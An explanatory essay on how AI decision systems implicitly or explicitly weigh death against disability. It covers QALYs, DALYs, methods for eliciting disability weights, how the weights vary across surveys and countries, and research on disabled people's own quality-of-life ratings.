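# How AI decision systems should compare death, disability and injury

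## What does it mean to compare a death with a disability?

Decision systems are computer programs that choose an action, rank people or options, or recommend a choice to a human who decides. A program that ranks patients for intensive care, allocates donated organs or plans a car's path around an obstacle may have to choose between an option with a small risk of death and one with a larger risk of permanent injury. To compare these options by their outcomes, it needs some measure of how bad a death is relative to a permanent injury.

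Health economists have worked with such rates since the 1970s and express them in two ways. A *disability weight* measures how much health a condition takes away, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). A *health-state utility* measures how good a state of health is, with 1 for full health, 0 for being dead and negative values for states that people judge worse than death. Researchers derive both from surveys in which people compare descriptions of ill health.

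### Counting in years

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by the utility of the health in which the person lives it:

QALYs = years lived × utility

If a person's health changes over time, the analyst multiplies utility by years for each period and adds the results. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of a 55-year-old woman with a long-term illness. Her utility is 0.61 and she has three years to live, which makes 0.61 × 3 = 1.83 QALYs. A new treatment would raise her utility to 0.97 and let her live for five years, which makes 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* compares treatments by their cost per unit of health gained, usually the QALY.

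The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, counts losses instead. One DALY, in the definition that the World Health Organization gives in WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021*, is the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with disability × disability weight)

Suppose one person dies with 30 years of life expectancy remaining, and another lives for 30 years with a spinal cord injury that has a weight of 0.6. The death accounts for 30 DALYs and the injury for 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the total is 48. (Published tables often use "years lived with disability" for the product, with the weight already inside it.)

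The figures for the injury come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing*, which starts from a utility of 0.4 and subtracts it from 1 to get a disability weight of 0.6. Analysts often use this shortcut, but it is only an approximation. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that utilities reflect how people value living in a health state, while disability weights since 2010 have reflected only people's judgments of how healthy someone in that state is. A Belgian comparison found that the two are correlated, but the relationship is not linear. A utility can also fall below zero, while a disability weight cannot exceed 1, so of the two measures, only QALYs allow a system to treat an outcome as worse than death.

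Multiplying years by a single number is valid only under fairly strict conditions, which Turner and colleagues set out for the QALY. The value of a health state must not depend on how long it lasts. People must be willing to give up the same fraction of their remaining life for a given improvement in health, whether they have five years left or fifty. They must also be indifferent between one extra year for certain and a coin toss between two extra years and none. Economists have tested this last condition, risk neutrality, more than the others, and studies of survival gambles consistently find that people don't meet it. Adding QALYs across people also requires the moral judgement that a QALY counts the same whoever gains it.

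### The weight inside a choice

A system can have a weight that nobody wrote down. Take a choice that affects people who all have 40 years left to live. Option A carries a 1% risk of death. Option B carries no risk of death but a 4% risk of paraplegia, the loss of movement in the legs. Let *w* be the disability weight of paraplegia. The expected loss per person is then:

- Option A: 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years of healthy life
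- Option B: 0.04 × *w* × 40 = 1.6*w* years of healthy life

B has the smaller loss when 1.6*w* is less than 0.4, or when *w* is below 0.25. A system that selects B is acting as if paraplegia had a weight below 0.25, and a system that selects A is acting as if the weight were higher. The 40 years cancel out as long as the number is the same for everyone, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of the risks.

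An *explicit weight* is one that the designers put into the system. An *implicit weight* is an unstated trade-off that an observer can infer from the system's choices. A single choice gives only an upper or a lower bound on the implicit weight, but more choices narrow the range. If the system selects B when the risk of paraplegia is 5% and switches to A at 6%, its implicit weight lies between about 0.17 and 0.20.

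Rules that don't mention weights can still imply extreme ones. "Minimise the number of deaths" selects B however high the risk of paraplegia is, which is equivalent to giving paraplegia a weight of 0. "Minimise the number of people who die or suffer a disabling injury" selects A until the two risks are equal, which is equivalent to a weight of 1. A designer could adopt either rule without considering how bad paraplegia is.

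The same reasoning applies to systems that only raise an alarm. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, consider a program that helps radiologists find cancer. For illustration, they assign values, from the medical facility's point of view, of 2 to a cancer found, −10 to a cancer missed, −1 to a false alarm and 1 to a correct all-clear. Missing a cancer is then 12 points worse than finding it, and a false alarm is 2 points worse than a correct all-clear, so the program should flag a scan whenever the probability of cancer exceeds one in seven. Conversely, an engineer who sets the threshold at one in seven, perhaps because it performed well in testing, has in effect decided that a missed cancer is six times as bad as a false alarm.

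This inference depends on the system minimising expected loss of health, when it may instead be following a legal rule or a pattern learned from its training data. It also depends on paraplegia not shortening life. If paraplegia took away four of the 40 years, the threshold would fall from 0.25 to about 0.17, because B would then carry a risk of lost years as well as disability. And a system's choices may not fit any single weight. If it chooses B in the example but elsewhere accepts a 1% risk of death to avoid a 2% risk of paraplegia, the first choice implies a weight below 0.25 and the second a weight above 0.5.

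Published weights for paraplegia fall on both sides of the threshold. Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014), in *Review of disability weight studies*, found values from 0.047 to 0.725, both from editions of the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health each disease and injury costs the world. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, list the study's 2013 weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck, which is roughly paraplegia, next to a Japanese one. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, add a Dutch figure. With 40 years remaining, option A always costs 0.40 years, and the weights give these results for option B:

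| Set of weights | Weight for paraplegia | Expected loss under B (years) | Option with the smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease, 1996 | 0.725 | 1.16 | A |
| Global Burden of Disease, 2010 (treated) | 0.047 | 0.08 | B |
| Global Burden of Disease, 2013 (treated) | 0.296 | 0.47 | A |
| Japan, 2021 (treated) | 0.388 | 0.62 | A |
| Netherlands, 2024 (treated) | 0.299 | 0.48 | A |

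A system using the 2010 weight would have chosen B, and updating it to the 2013 weight would have reversed the choice. The later figures are less certain than they look. The 95% uncertainty interval is 0.198 to 0.414 for the 2013 weight and 0.212 to 0.399 for the Dutch one, so both include 0.25. The Dutch figure also doesn't independently support the 2013 one, because Haagsma and Charalampous used the 2013 weights to set their scale.

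### Three uses of a weight

People who disagree about weights often have different uses for them in mind. One use is measuring the health of a population. The first Global Burden of Disease study, which the World Bank commissioned in 1992, ranked depression fourth among the causes of lost healthy life. Mathers, Ezzati and Lopez (2007), in *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases*, recall that this surprised health officials, who were used to death statistics. The recent edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), feeds data from more than 310,000 sources into statistical models. These models are automated systems too, but running them does not directly give or deny anyone treatment.

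In a burden study, a high weight means that people judge a condition to take away a lot of health. It is not a judgement about the worth of those who have the condition, as Turner and colleagues point out, or even about how well their lives go. *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* gives the example of paraplegia, to which many people adapt, so that their well-being improves while their physical health stays much the same. So an engineer who uses a weight from a burden study to decide between A and B has moved from a judgement about health to a judgement about which risks are worth running. The burden study does not justify that step, though it may be defensible on other grounds.

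Another job is to choose between treatments or policies. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for Britain's National Health Service, divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it produces. Since April 2026, according to POST, NICE has compared the result with a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Software does this job when it compares vaccination programmes, sets the alarm level of a screening tool, or advises one patient on two operations. The single patient is a much easier case than a policy, because the risks and benefits fall on the same person, who can say how bad paraplegia would be for them.

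The remaining job is choosing between people who need the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two patients who need the same knee operation, one of whom has serious asthma. Ranking by QALYs can put the patient with asthma second, because each year that patient lives after the operation counts for less, even though the asthma has nothing to do with the knee. Programs that order a transplant waiting list or rank patients for the last ventilator make this kind of choice, whether or not they use QALYs.

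Scholars disagree about whether choosing between treatments really differs from choosing between people. In *A NICE Fallacy* (2007), Quigley accepts using QALYs to pick the best treatment for one patient but objects to using them to compare patients. Some patients then get lower priority because of their quality of life or the years they have left. She thinks this is a judgement on the value of their lives, whether or not anyone can identify them. In *Not a NICE fallacy* (2008), the health economists Claxton and Culyer deny that NICE assesses the worth of people's lives at all.

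Both sides are partly right. NICE can reject a drug for reasons unrelated to its users' health, such as a high price or a very small benefit. But when a treatment extends life, the patient's existing health directly affects the calculation, because an extra year for someone with a utility of 0.5 counts as half a QALY. The charge of discrimination against disabled people has force in these cases.

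### Identified and statistical persons

Quigley's phrase "identifiable or not" touches on the distinction between statistical and identified people, which is important for automated systems. A *statistical* person is one of an expected number of victims whom nobody can pick out in advance, while an *identified* person is already known to be the one at risk. If 1,000 people face the choice from the example, option A leads to about 10 deaths and option B to about 40 cases of paraplegia, and all of these victims are statistical.

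Suppose a blood test identifies ten people whom option A will kill, and shows that it will leave the other 990 unharmed. The totals are still 10 deaths and 40 cases of paraplegia, and the threshold is still 0.25. Before the test, each of the 1,000 people could have accepted A as a reasonable gamble for themselves, but afterwards those ten could not. The DALY total is the same before and after the test, and people disagree about whether it should be.

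Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, describe an "identified lives effect": people are more inclined to help those identified as being at high risk than those who face similar harm but have not been identified. One result is that societies tend to favour treatment over prevention. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis*, find that benefit-cost analysis does not systematically favour identified lives. They also treat the distinction between identified and statistical lives as a matter of degree, which depends on how much is known about how risk varies between people.

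A model that estimates each patient's chance of survival has the same effect as the blood test in the example, and the better its estimates, the closer the patients come to being identified. The designers of a transplant formula choose it for future patients they cannot name, but the program then applies it to a list of named people, one of whom gets the organ. The people in front of an automated car are particular people who are physically present, but the software has little information about them beyond their positions, speeds and rough shapes. A general-purpose chatbot can face any of these situations, depending on whether the user is a statistician, a health minister or a doctor with two patients and one bed.

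## Where do the numerical weights for disability and injury come from?

Answers to surveys about ill health depend a lot on how researchers ask. Most published weights and utilities come from four kinds of question: the standard gamble, the time trade-off, the person trade-off and the paired comparison. The examples below use one imaginary lifelong injury and one perfectly consistent respondent, and treat the disability weight as 1 minus the utility.

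### The four questions

In a *standard gamble*, the respondent chooses between living with the injury for certain and a risky cure. The blogger jefftk (2014), in *Disability Weights*, gives a plain version: would you have surgery that could restore you to full health, without lengthening your life, but had a 20% chance of killing you? The interviewer changes the risk until the respondent finds the two options equally good. Suppose this happens at 25%. The surgery then offers a 75% chance of full health, with a utility of 1, and a 25% chance of death, with a utility of 0:

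utility of the injury = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

The disability weight is therefore 0.25.

A *time trade-off* replaces the risk with a shorter life. For example, researchers ask respondents whether they would rather live for ten years with the injury or for seven years in full health. If a respondent finds ten years with the injury and 7.5 years in full health equally good, then 10 × utility = 7.5, and the utility is again 0.75.

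In a *person trade-off*, people choose between programmes that would help others. For example, one programme would save 1,000 people from dying, and another would save 4,000 people from a particular injury. If the two seem equally good to someone, then 1,000 × 1 = 4,000 × weight, so the injury's weight is 0.25. This is the same four-to-one ratio as in the earlier choice between a 1% risk of death and a 4% risk of paraplegia.

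Real respondents are less consistent, partly because their answers to each of these questions depend on more than health. Schroeder points out in *Value choices in summary measures of population health* that standard gamble answers also depend on people's attitude to risk, time trade-off answers on how they feel about time and duration, and person trade-off answers on their views about distribution. Someone who hates risking their life might refuse the surgery at a 5% risk of death, which implies a weight below 0.05, and still give up two and a half years to be rid of the injury.

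In a *paired comparison*, the respondent reads short descriptions of two people and says which of them is healthier, without having to consider any sacrifice. The method's main attraction is that people with little or no schooling can answer the question. But a single answer only ranks the two people by health, and the question doesn't mention death, so researchers need further steps to get a weight.

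### States worse than dead

Some people would rather die at once than live for ten years in a particular state. The ordinary time trade-off can't record how much rather, because its lowest possible answer is zero years of full health, which gives a utility of 0. The *composite* time trade-off gets round this by putting ten years of full health in front of the bad state. The respondent now compares two lives:

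- ten years in full health, then ten years in the bad state, then death
- *x* years in full health, then death

If the respondent judges the two equally good when *x* is 4, then 10 + 10 × utility = 4, so the utility is −0.6. The respondent has given up six good years to avoid ten bad ones. The lowest possible score is −1, because *x* can't fall below zero. That limit depends on the design of the question. It would be −2 if the ten bad years came after twenty good years instead of ten.

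A standard gamble can also measure utilities below zero, for states that respondents consider worse than death. The respondent then chooses between certain death and a treatment that may restore full health but otherwise leaves the patient in the bad state. If the respondent is indifferent when the chance of success is 37.5%, the bad state has a utility of −0.6, because 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × (−0.6) = 0, which is the utility of death.

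Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) used the composite time trade-off to produce the newest British utilities, which they present in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire on which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at one of five levels. That makes 3,125 possible states, too many to ask about. Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults, mostly by video call, and asked each of them to value ten states. The interviews covered 102 states, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate values for the rest.

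The worst state, with the most severe problems on all five dimensions, has a utility of −0.567. In the value set from the 1990s, which was for an older, three-level version of the questionnaire, the worst state had a utility of −0.594. The lowest value has changed little in about thirty years, although anxiety or depression and usual activities now carry more weight.

Because the worst state has a negative utility, ten years in it amount to −5.67 QALYs, and a program that maximised QALYs would count keeping such a patient alive as a loss, whatever the patient wanted. The utility is also an estimate of what the general public think when they imagine the state, and whether disabled people should be asked instead is disputed.

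Changing the value set can change decisions about treatment. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, by the British drug industry's trade body, ABPI, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set. NICE cites an analysis in which the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59% for medicines that don't affect how long people live. An increase of 59% would move a medicine from £25,000 per QALY, the bottom of NICE's threshold range, to £39,750, above the top of the range, even though the medicine helped patients as much as before.

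### From ten experts to 30,000 respondents

The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study first got its weights from ten medical experts, who valued 483 health states for the 1996 edition, according to a review of weight studies by Haagsma and colleagues. The experts met in Geneva and used person trade-offs to agree on weights for 22 "indicator" conditions, then placed the remaining conditions by comparing them with those 22.

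The panel used two variants of the person trade-off. One was similar to the example above. In the other, members compared prolonging the lives of 1,000 healthy people with prolonging those of a larger number of people who had the condition. To give a condition any weight above zero, a member had to accept that it takes more than 1,000 disabled people's lives to match 1,000 healthy people's lives. Critics objected to this on ethical grounds and also objected to the panel's composition.

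Nine other groups of experts repeated the exercise, and their average agreed fairly well with the Geneva results, but this mainly shows that experts agree with one another. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier comparison in Zimbabwe. Health professionals' rankings of the 22 indicator conditions there had a correlation of 0.91 with the GBD's rankings, but only 0.34 with those of the Zimbabwean public.

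For the 2010 edition, the GBD researchers re-estimated the weights by surveying the general public. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) reports the responses of 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 who answered through an open website. Respondents compared pairs of health states from a set of 220, which the researchers described in everyday language, mostly without naming the disease.

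The 2013 edition added a survey of 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, which Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) report in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which presents results from the 2021 edition, still takes its weights from these surveys.

### Turning "who is healthier?" into a weight

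The 2010 method estimates how far apart two health states are from how much respondents disagree about which is healthier. The states are probably far apart if almost everyone chooses the same one, and probably close together if respondents split evenly.

*Probit regression* makes this exact. It assumes that people's impressions of how healthy a state is follow a bell curve around a typical value. Suppose 69% of respondents call X healthier than Y, and 69% call Y healthier than Z. Each 69% corresponds to a gap of half a unit. The two gaps add up to one unit, so the model predicts that 84% will call X healthier than Z. Salomon and colleagues fitted 379,492 answers in this way to find the positions that best matched them all.

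These gaps show how reliably people can tell two states apart, which may not be the same as how much worse one of them is. If one description differs from another only by mentioning slightly more pain, nearly everyone might rank them the same way, and the model would place them far apart.

The probit scale also has no fixed zero and no position for death. To supply these, the researchers used *population health equivalence* questions, which are a form of person trade-off. The respondent imagines two health programmes and says which produced the greater benefit to the health of the population. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that causes rapid death. The other prevented a larger number, between 1,500 and 10,000, from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes a particular health problem for life. If the programmes are equally beneficial when the second covers 4,000 people,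 the weight for that health problem is 1,000 ÷ 4,000 = 0.25.

The researchers asked these questions about only 30 states. For those states, they fitted a line between the probit positions and the logarithm of the odds, ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)), where *w* is the weight. They then used the line to convert the other states' positions into weights. Suppose one state has a weight of 0.1, another has a weight of 0.5, and a third lies halfway between them on the probit scale. The odds for the first two are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 to 3, so the third state gets a weight of 0.25, whereas simple averaging would give 0.3. This conversion keeps every weight between 0 and 1, even if every respondent believes that some states are worse than death.

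Anchoring is the most important step for comparing deaths with injuries, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. The population health equivalence questions appeared only in the web survey, not in the household surveys. About 4,000 people answered them, and 93% of the web survey's respondents had higher education. Salomon and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether people in different countries make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal outcomes. The questions also offered no number above 10,000, so the answers can show that a weight is below 0.1 but not how far below, and 58 of the 220 weights are under 0.05.

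Later attempts to repeat the anchoring in the general population failed. In the European survey, raising the number of people in the second programme from 1,500 to 10,000 should have made it much more attractive, but the share of respondents who chose it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated and 19 among the most educated. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports that about half of respondents in Japan chose the second programme however severe the condition was. Many people were probably answering at random. The European, Japanese and Dutch teams all used the GBD's existing anchors instead, so their surveys add evidence about which disabilities are worse than others, but not about how any disability compares with death.

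### How the injury weights have moved

The table gives the weights for some serious injuries in the 2010 and 2013 editions, with the Japanese and Dutch figures alongside. "Treated" covers aids such as a wheelchair or an artificial leg.

| Condition (lifelong) | GBD 2010 | GBD 2013 | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, treated | 0.369 | 0.589 | 0.637 | 0.519 |
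| Spinal cord injury at the neck, untreated | 0.673 | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.709 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.047 | 0.296 | 0.388 | 0.299 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, untreated | 0.440 | 0.623 | 0.564 | 0.589 |
| Blindness | 0.195 | 0.187 | 0.427 | 0.145 |
| Severe brain injury | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.455 | 0.517 |
| Loss of one leg, treated | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.037 |
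| Loss of one leg, untreated | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.233 | 0.219 |

(Road-safety regulators use separate figures, which express an injury as a fraction of the sum they assign to preventing a death.)

The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose sixfold between 2010 and 2013. In the 2010 edition it was less than half the weight for mild chronic neck pain, which was 0.101. The main reason seems to be that the 2010 description left out incontinence and a later European survey added it. That survey also had different respondents, but this is unlikely to explain much of the change, because for 82% of the states whose descriptions stayed the same, the European weight fell within the GBD's 2010 uncertainty interval. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after its description was similarly revised to mention the social isolation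 that deafness can cause. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) concludes that weights are sensitive to the details of the description. Whether respondents imagined a temporary or a chronic state made almost no difference.

The weight for blindness had earlier moved in the other direction, falling from 0.60 in the World Health Organization's 2004 update, which mostly kept the panel's figures, to 0.195 in 2010. One death is as great a loss as 1.7 cases of blindness lasting the same number of years under the older weight, and 5.1 under the newer one. In the same revision, the weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to 0.01, while the weight for untreated epilepsy rose from 0.15 to 0.42. Salomon and colleagues think the fall for blindness may be partly due to the new question, because respondents were now judging health and not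 how well a person's life goes. They suspect the weights for drug dependence were high because the descriptions named the drug use and respondents disapproved of it.

### How far the numbers travel

In its summary of *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, the institute that runs the GBD concluded from the 2010 surveys that there is "a nearly universal construct of human health". Its evidence was that each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

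However, two sets of weights can correlate highly and still disagree widely. As jefftk points out, if Indonesians thought the worst disabilities were 10% as bad as death and Peruvians thought they were 90% as bad, the two countries' weights could still correlate perfectly. Large disagreements can also occur when both sets of weights share an anchor, as in the Japanese study of 37,318 respondents. Its weights correlate with the GBD's at 0.88, but 55 of the 226 comparable states differ by more than a factor of two, and the Japanese weight is higher in 41 of those. Losing a toe, for example, has a weight of 0.080 in Japan and 0.006 in the GBD. Injuries, pain and the loss of sight or hearing generally have higher weights in Japan, while mental illness generally has lower ones.

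Some of these differences come from problems with the survey rather than from values. The Japanese respondents rated a moderate acute infection worse than a severe one (0.424 against 0.242), and moderate anaemia worse than severe anaemia. The researchers suspect that the translations did not convey the difference in severity. Respondents who saw the same pair twice also contradicted themselves 22% of the time. But translation errors are unlikely to explain why Japanese weights are higher for nearly every amputation and lower for most mental disorders. An older ranking exercise in 14 countries found a similar pattern in Japan.

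The Dutch study by Haagsma and Charalampous compared its weights for 140 health states with those from the European survey. The two sets had a correlation of 0.94, but 76 of the Dutch weights fell outside the European uncertainty intervals. That count overstates the disagreement because it ignores the uncertainty in the Dutch weights, which come from only 3,994 respondents. Some of the Dutch results are hard to believe. Profound intellectual disability has a lower weight than the moderate form, and severe dementia has a lower weight than moderate dementia. Age, sex, education and chronic illness made almost no difference to how the Dutch respondents ranked the states.

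The largest disagreement with the GBD comes from Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town, where Neethling and colleagues interviewed 677 people about 51 health states, using the GBD's own descriptions and software. Their weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the GBD's. An untreated forearm fracture had a weight of 0.488, against 0.043 in the GBD, and severe intellectual disability had the lowest weight. The researchers suggest that people in Lavender Hill value physical mobility more than cognitive ability. This would make sense where many people depend on manual work and an untreated injury can cost them their income.

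Another possible explanation is that many respondents found the questions confusing. Moderate vision loss came out as worse than blindness. Each respondent also answered one time trade-off question, and those answers tended to rank conditions in the opposite order to the paired comparisons. For the untreated loss of a leg, the time trade-off gave a weight of 0.052 and the paired comparisons gave 0.504. For a treated spinal cord injury at the neck, the figures were 0.700 and 0.306. Neethling and colleagues set the time trade-offs aside and used the GBD's scale instead. The study is good evidence that the GBD's methods can fail in a poor community, but much weaker evidence about what people there value.

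### Do the weights measure health or express values?

Since 2010, the GBD researchers have maintained that their weights describe an amount of health. People can easily say that someone with a mild cold is healthier than someone in bed with pneumonia, and the surveys are meant to measure how much healthier.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that anyone can quantify health in this way, and Schroeder finds the argument persuasive. Pneumonia can be ranked as worse than a mild cold because it affects much the same functions, but more severely. Deafness and chronic back pain have almost nothing in common, so saying which leaves a person less healthy overall seems to require a value judgement about how much hearing matters compared with freedom from pain.

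The surveys give the GBD side some support. In the European results, profound intellectual disability has a weight of 0.213, and chronic back pain with leg pain has 0.395. Yet few people would choose the disability over the back pain for themselves or their child. The European researchers suggest that respondents may not think of some conditions as "being ill". If so, respondents were distinguishing between poor health and a worse life, as the GBD researchers wanted. But this makes the weights less suitable for choosing between injuries, because a system that used these two numbers to decide which risk to avoid would protect people from back pain first.

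Schroeder uses an analogy to separate a measure from its use. Someone who chooses a flat by floor area alone assumes that a square foot of cupboard is worth as much as a square foot of kitchen, but someone who only measures the area does not. Similarly, a table of weights need not imply that anyone should minimise the total. By Schroeder's strict test, a measure contains values only if its makers chose or shaped it for ethical reasons. The GBD's current weights may be free of values in this sense, even if the quantity they are supposed to measure doesn't exist.

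The Global Burden of Disease study uses one weight for paraplegia everywhere, although living with it is different in a city with ramps and lifts than in a mountain village without them. Christopher Murray, who led the study from the start, defended this in 1996 on egalitarian grounds. He made a similar choice about people who have two conditions at once. The original study added the two weights, so two conditions weighted 0.2 each came to 0.4. Murray's reason was that going blind should not count for less because a person already had another disability. He accepted that adding could give some people a total above 1, which would rate their condition as worse than death on a scale that isn't supposed to allow it. The 2010 edition instead multiplied the fractions of health that remained, which gives a combined weight of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the second condition adds only 0.16.

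The descriptive view is least convincing when disabilities are compared with death, which anchors the scale. The GBD researchers can say that death has a weight of 1 by definition because it removes all health, but that doesn't settle what fraction of a person's health paraplegia removes. A respondent asked whether preventing 1,000 deaths or 4,000 cases of paralysis did more for a population's health has nothing to measure, and can probably consult only their own opinion of which outcome is worse.

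## Do disabled people rate their lives as low as the weights imply?

Most people who answer valuation surveys have never lived in the states they are asked to value, and those with experience of these states often describe them more favourably. The *disability paradox* is the finding that many disabled people rate their quality of life much higher than others expect. For the best-known study of it, *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent. Pain and fatigue were common complaints among those who gave lower ratings, as *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* notes.

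The gap between expectation and experience is wider in emergency medicine. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994) compares 153 nurses, technicians and doctors at three trauma centres with 128 people who had survived a high-level spinal cord injury. Only 18% of the staff imagined they would be glad to be alive after such a severe injury, but 92% of the survivors were glad. Only 17% of the staff expected that their quality of life would be average or better, but 86% of the survivors said theirs was. These expectations could affect treatment, since 28% of the staff thought future quality of life should help decide which interventions a patient gets. The survivors' figures may be somewhat too high, because people who died or refused treatment could not answer.

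These percentages don't directly contradict any utility or disability weight. A life-satisfaction score can't be converted into a utility, because the bottom of the scale is not death. The Global Burden of Disease weights are meant to describe only health. A fairer test is to ask patients and other people the same valuation question.

*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies that compared how patients and other people value health states. Patients' values were only 0.05 higher on the time trade-off, with no clear difference on the standard gamble. The time trade-off gap was 0.02 when both groups valued a written description, but 0.24 when patients valued their own health. The larger figure rests on only three estimates, and Peeters draws no practical conclusions from it. If it holds up, being ill does little to change how people value a written description of illness, but patients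 valuing their own health take into account something the description leaves out.

Other researchers doubt that there is much of a gap. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues found no statistically significant gap (*A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, 2006). Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues suspect that most of the reported differences come from the measurement methods (*Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, 2011).

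### What happens after an injury

To find out how a disability changes people's lives, researchers need to follow the same people from before it began. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used a British household survey and counted people as disabled if they were too disabled to work. They had at least five consecutive years of answers from 61 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, this group's average life satisfaction was about 4.8 in the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later. In an even smaller group whose disability came from an accident, satisfaction fell by nearly two points and then recovered slightly more than half of that.

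The main estimates use the whole survey and adjust for income, age and other circumstances. Severe disability, which leaves a person unable to do at least one everyday activity such as dressing or climbing stairs, lowered satisfaction by 0.60 points at first and by about 0.41 after three years, a recovery of about a third. For moderate disability, the loss shrank from 0.41 to 0.20, a recovery of about half.

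These results depend on using a *fixed-effects* model, which compares each person with the same person in other years. When Oswald and Powdthavee used a model that also draws on differences between people, the recovery disappeared. A psychologist who analysed the same surveys with a technique closer to that second model concluded that people hardly adapt to disability, and Oswald and Powdthavee could not fully explain the disagreement. The fixed-effects estimates seem the better guide, because people who became disabled were already less satisfied than average beforehand, and in a comparison between people that earlier difference can look like an effect of the disability. But even these estimates show a lasting loss. Oswald and Powdthavee also point out that the disabled people in a 1978 study of accident victims were less satisfied than the comparison group, although writers often cite the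 study as proof that paraplegics are as happy as anyone else.

Later studies also find a large initial loss and incomplete recovery. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) followed 9,543 people in the UK who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction and their ratings of their own health both dropped sharply, and life satisfaction recovered more. *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) studied more than 3,500 older Europeans who had begun to have trouble with daily activities such as washing or dressing. On average, people whose difficulties were short-lived returned to their earlier well-being, while those with lasting difficulties adapted much less. A study that mixes the two groups will therefore overstate how well people adapt to lasting difficulties.

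*Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury* (Dixon, Derrett and colleagues, 2023) found that 67% of participants in New Zealand were satisfied with life 18 months after their injury and 78% after ten years. Six months after the injury, 90% recalled having been satisfied before it. Among those with the most severe grade of injury, 14 of 32 were satisfied at 18 months, and 11 of the 16 who took part at ten years. The sample shrank from 118 people to 63, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to who remained.

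The same problem is much worse in an American study that began in 1973 with 256 people. *The natural course of spinal cord injury* (Krause, Newman and colleagues, 2016) reports on the 49 who completed all five surveys over 40 years. They rated their adjustment at 8.1 out of 10 at the start and 8.6 at the end. People who later dropped out, mostly because they died, had started at 7.2. Even among the 49, satisfaction with health, social life and sex life declined, although satisfaction with employment rose.

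### Why the ratings differ

The simplest explanation is adaptation. People learn new skills, find different things to enjoy and stop noticing some of what they have lost. The public may not anticipate this. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a "focusing illusion", in which healthy people imagining a disability think only about the parts of life that would change. For example, someone imagining paraplegia thinks of the stairs but overlooks evenings with friends, which would go on much as before.

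Disabled people may also use the rating scale differently. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) compares this to two teachers who agree about an essay's quality but grade it differently. If a wheelchair user's 7 out of 10 means "good, for someone in my position", it may describe a worse life than the same person's 7 did before the injury. A person can also give the same score as before because they now expect less of life and so really are as content. *Response shifting*, a review, found signs of changed standards in ten of 14 interview studies with patients. Some patients compared themselves with people in poorer health, and others had deliberately lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment.

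Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- **Mood during the day.** A report of how someone feels right now relies less on a standard for a whole life. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, collected such reports from dialysis patients, and Oswald and Powdthavee summarise the result as little evidence that the patients were less happy than healthy people. That favours adaptation.
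- **Direct comparisons.** Researchers can ask whether life is better or worse than before the injury, as well as asking for a score. If the score has recovered but the person says that life is worse, the scale has probably shifted. Memory is the weak point of this test.
- **Trade-offs.** A time trade-off has no "7 out of 10" to reinterpret, so a changed rating scale can't easily explain the 0.24 gap that Peeters found there. Peeters suggests another possibility, which is that people are reluctant to give up something they already have, including a state of health.
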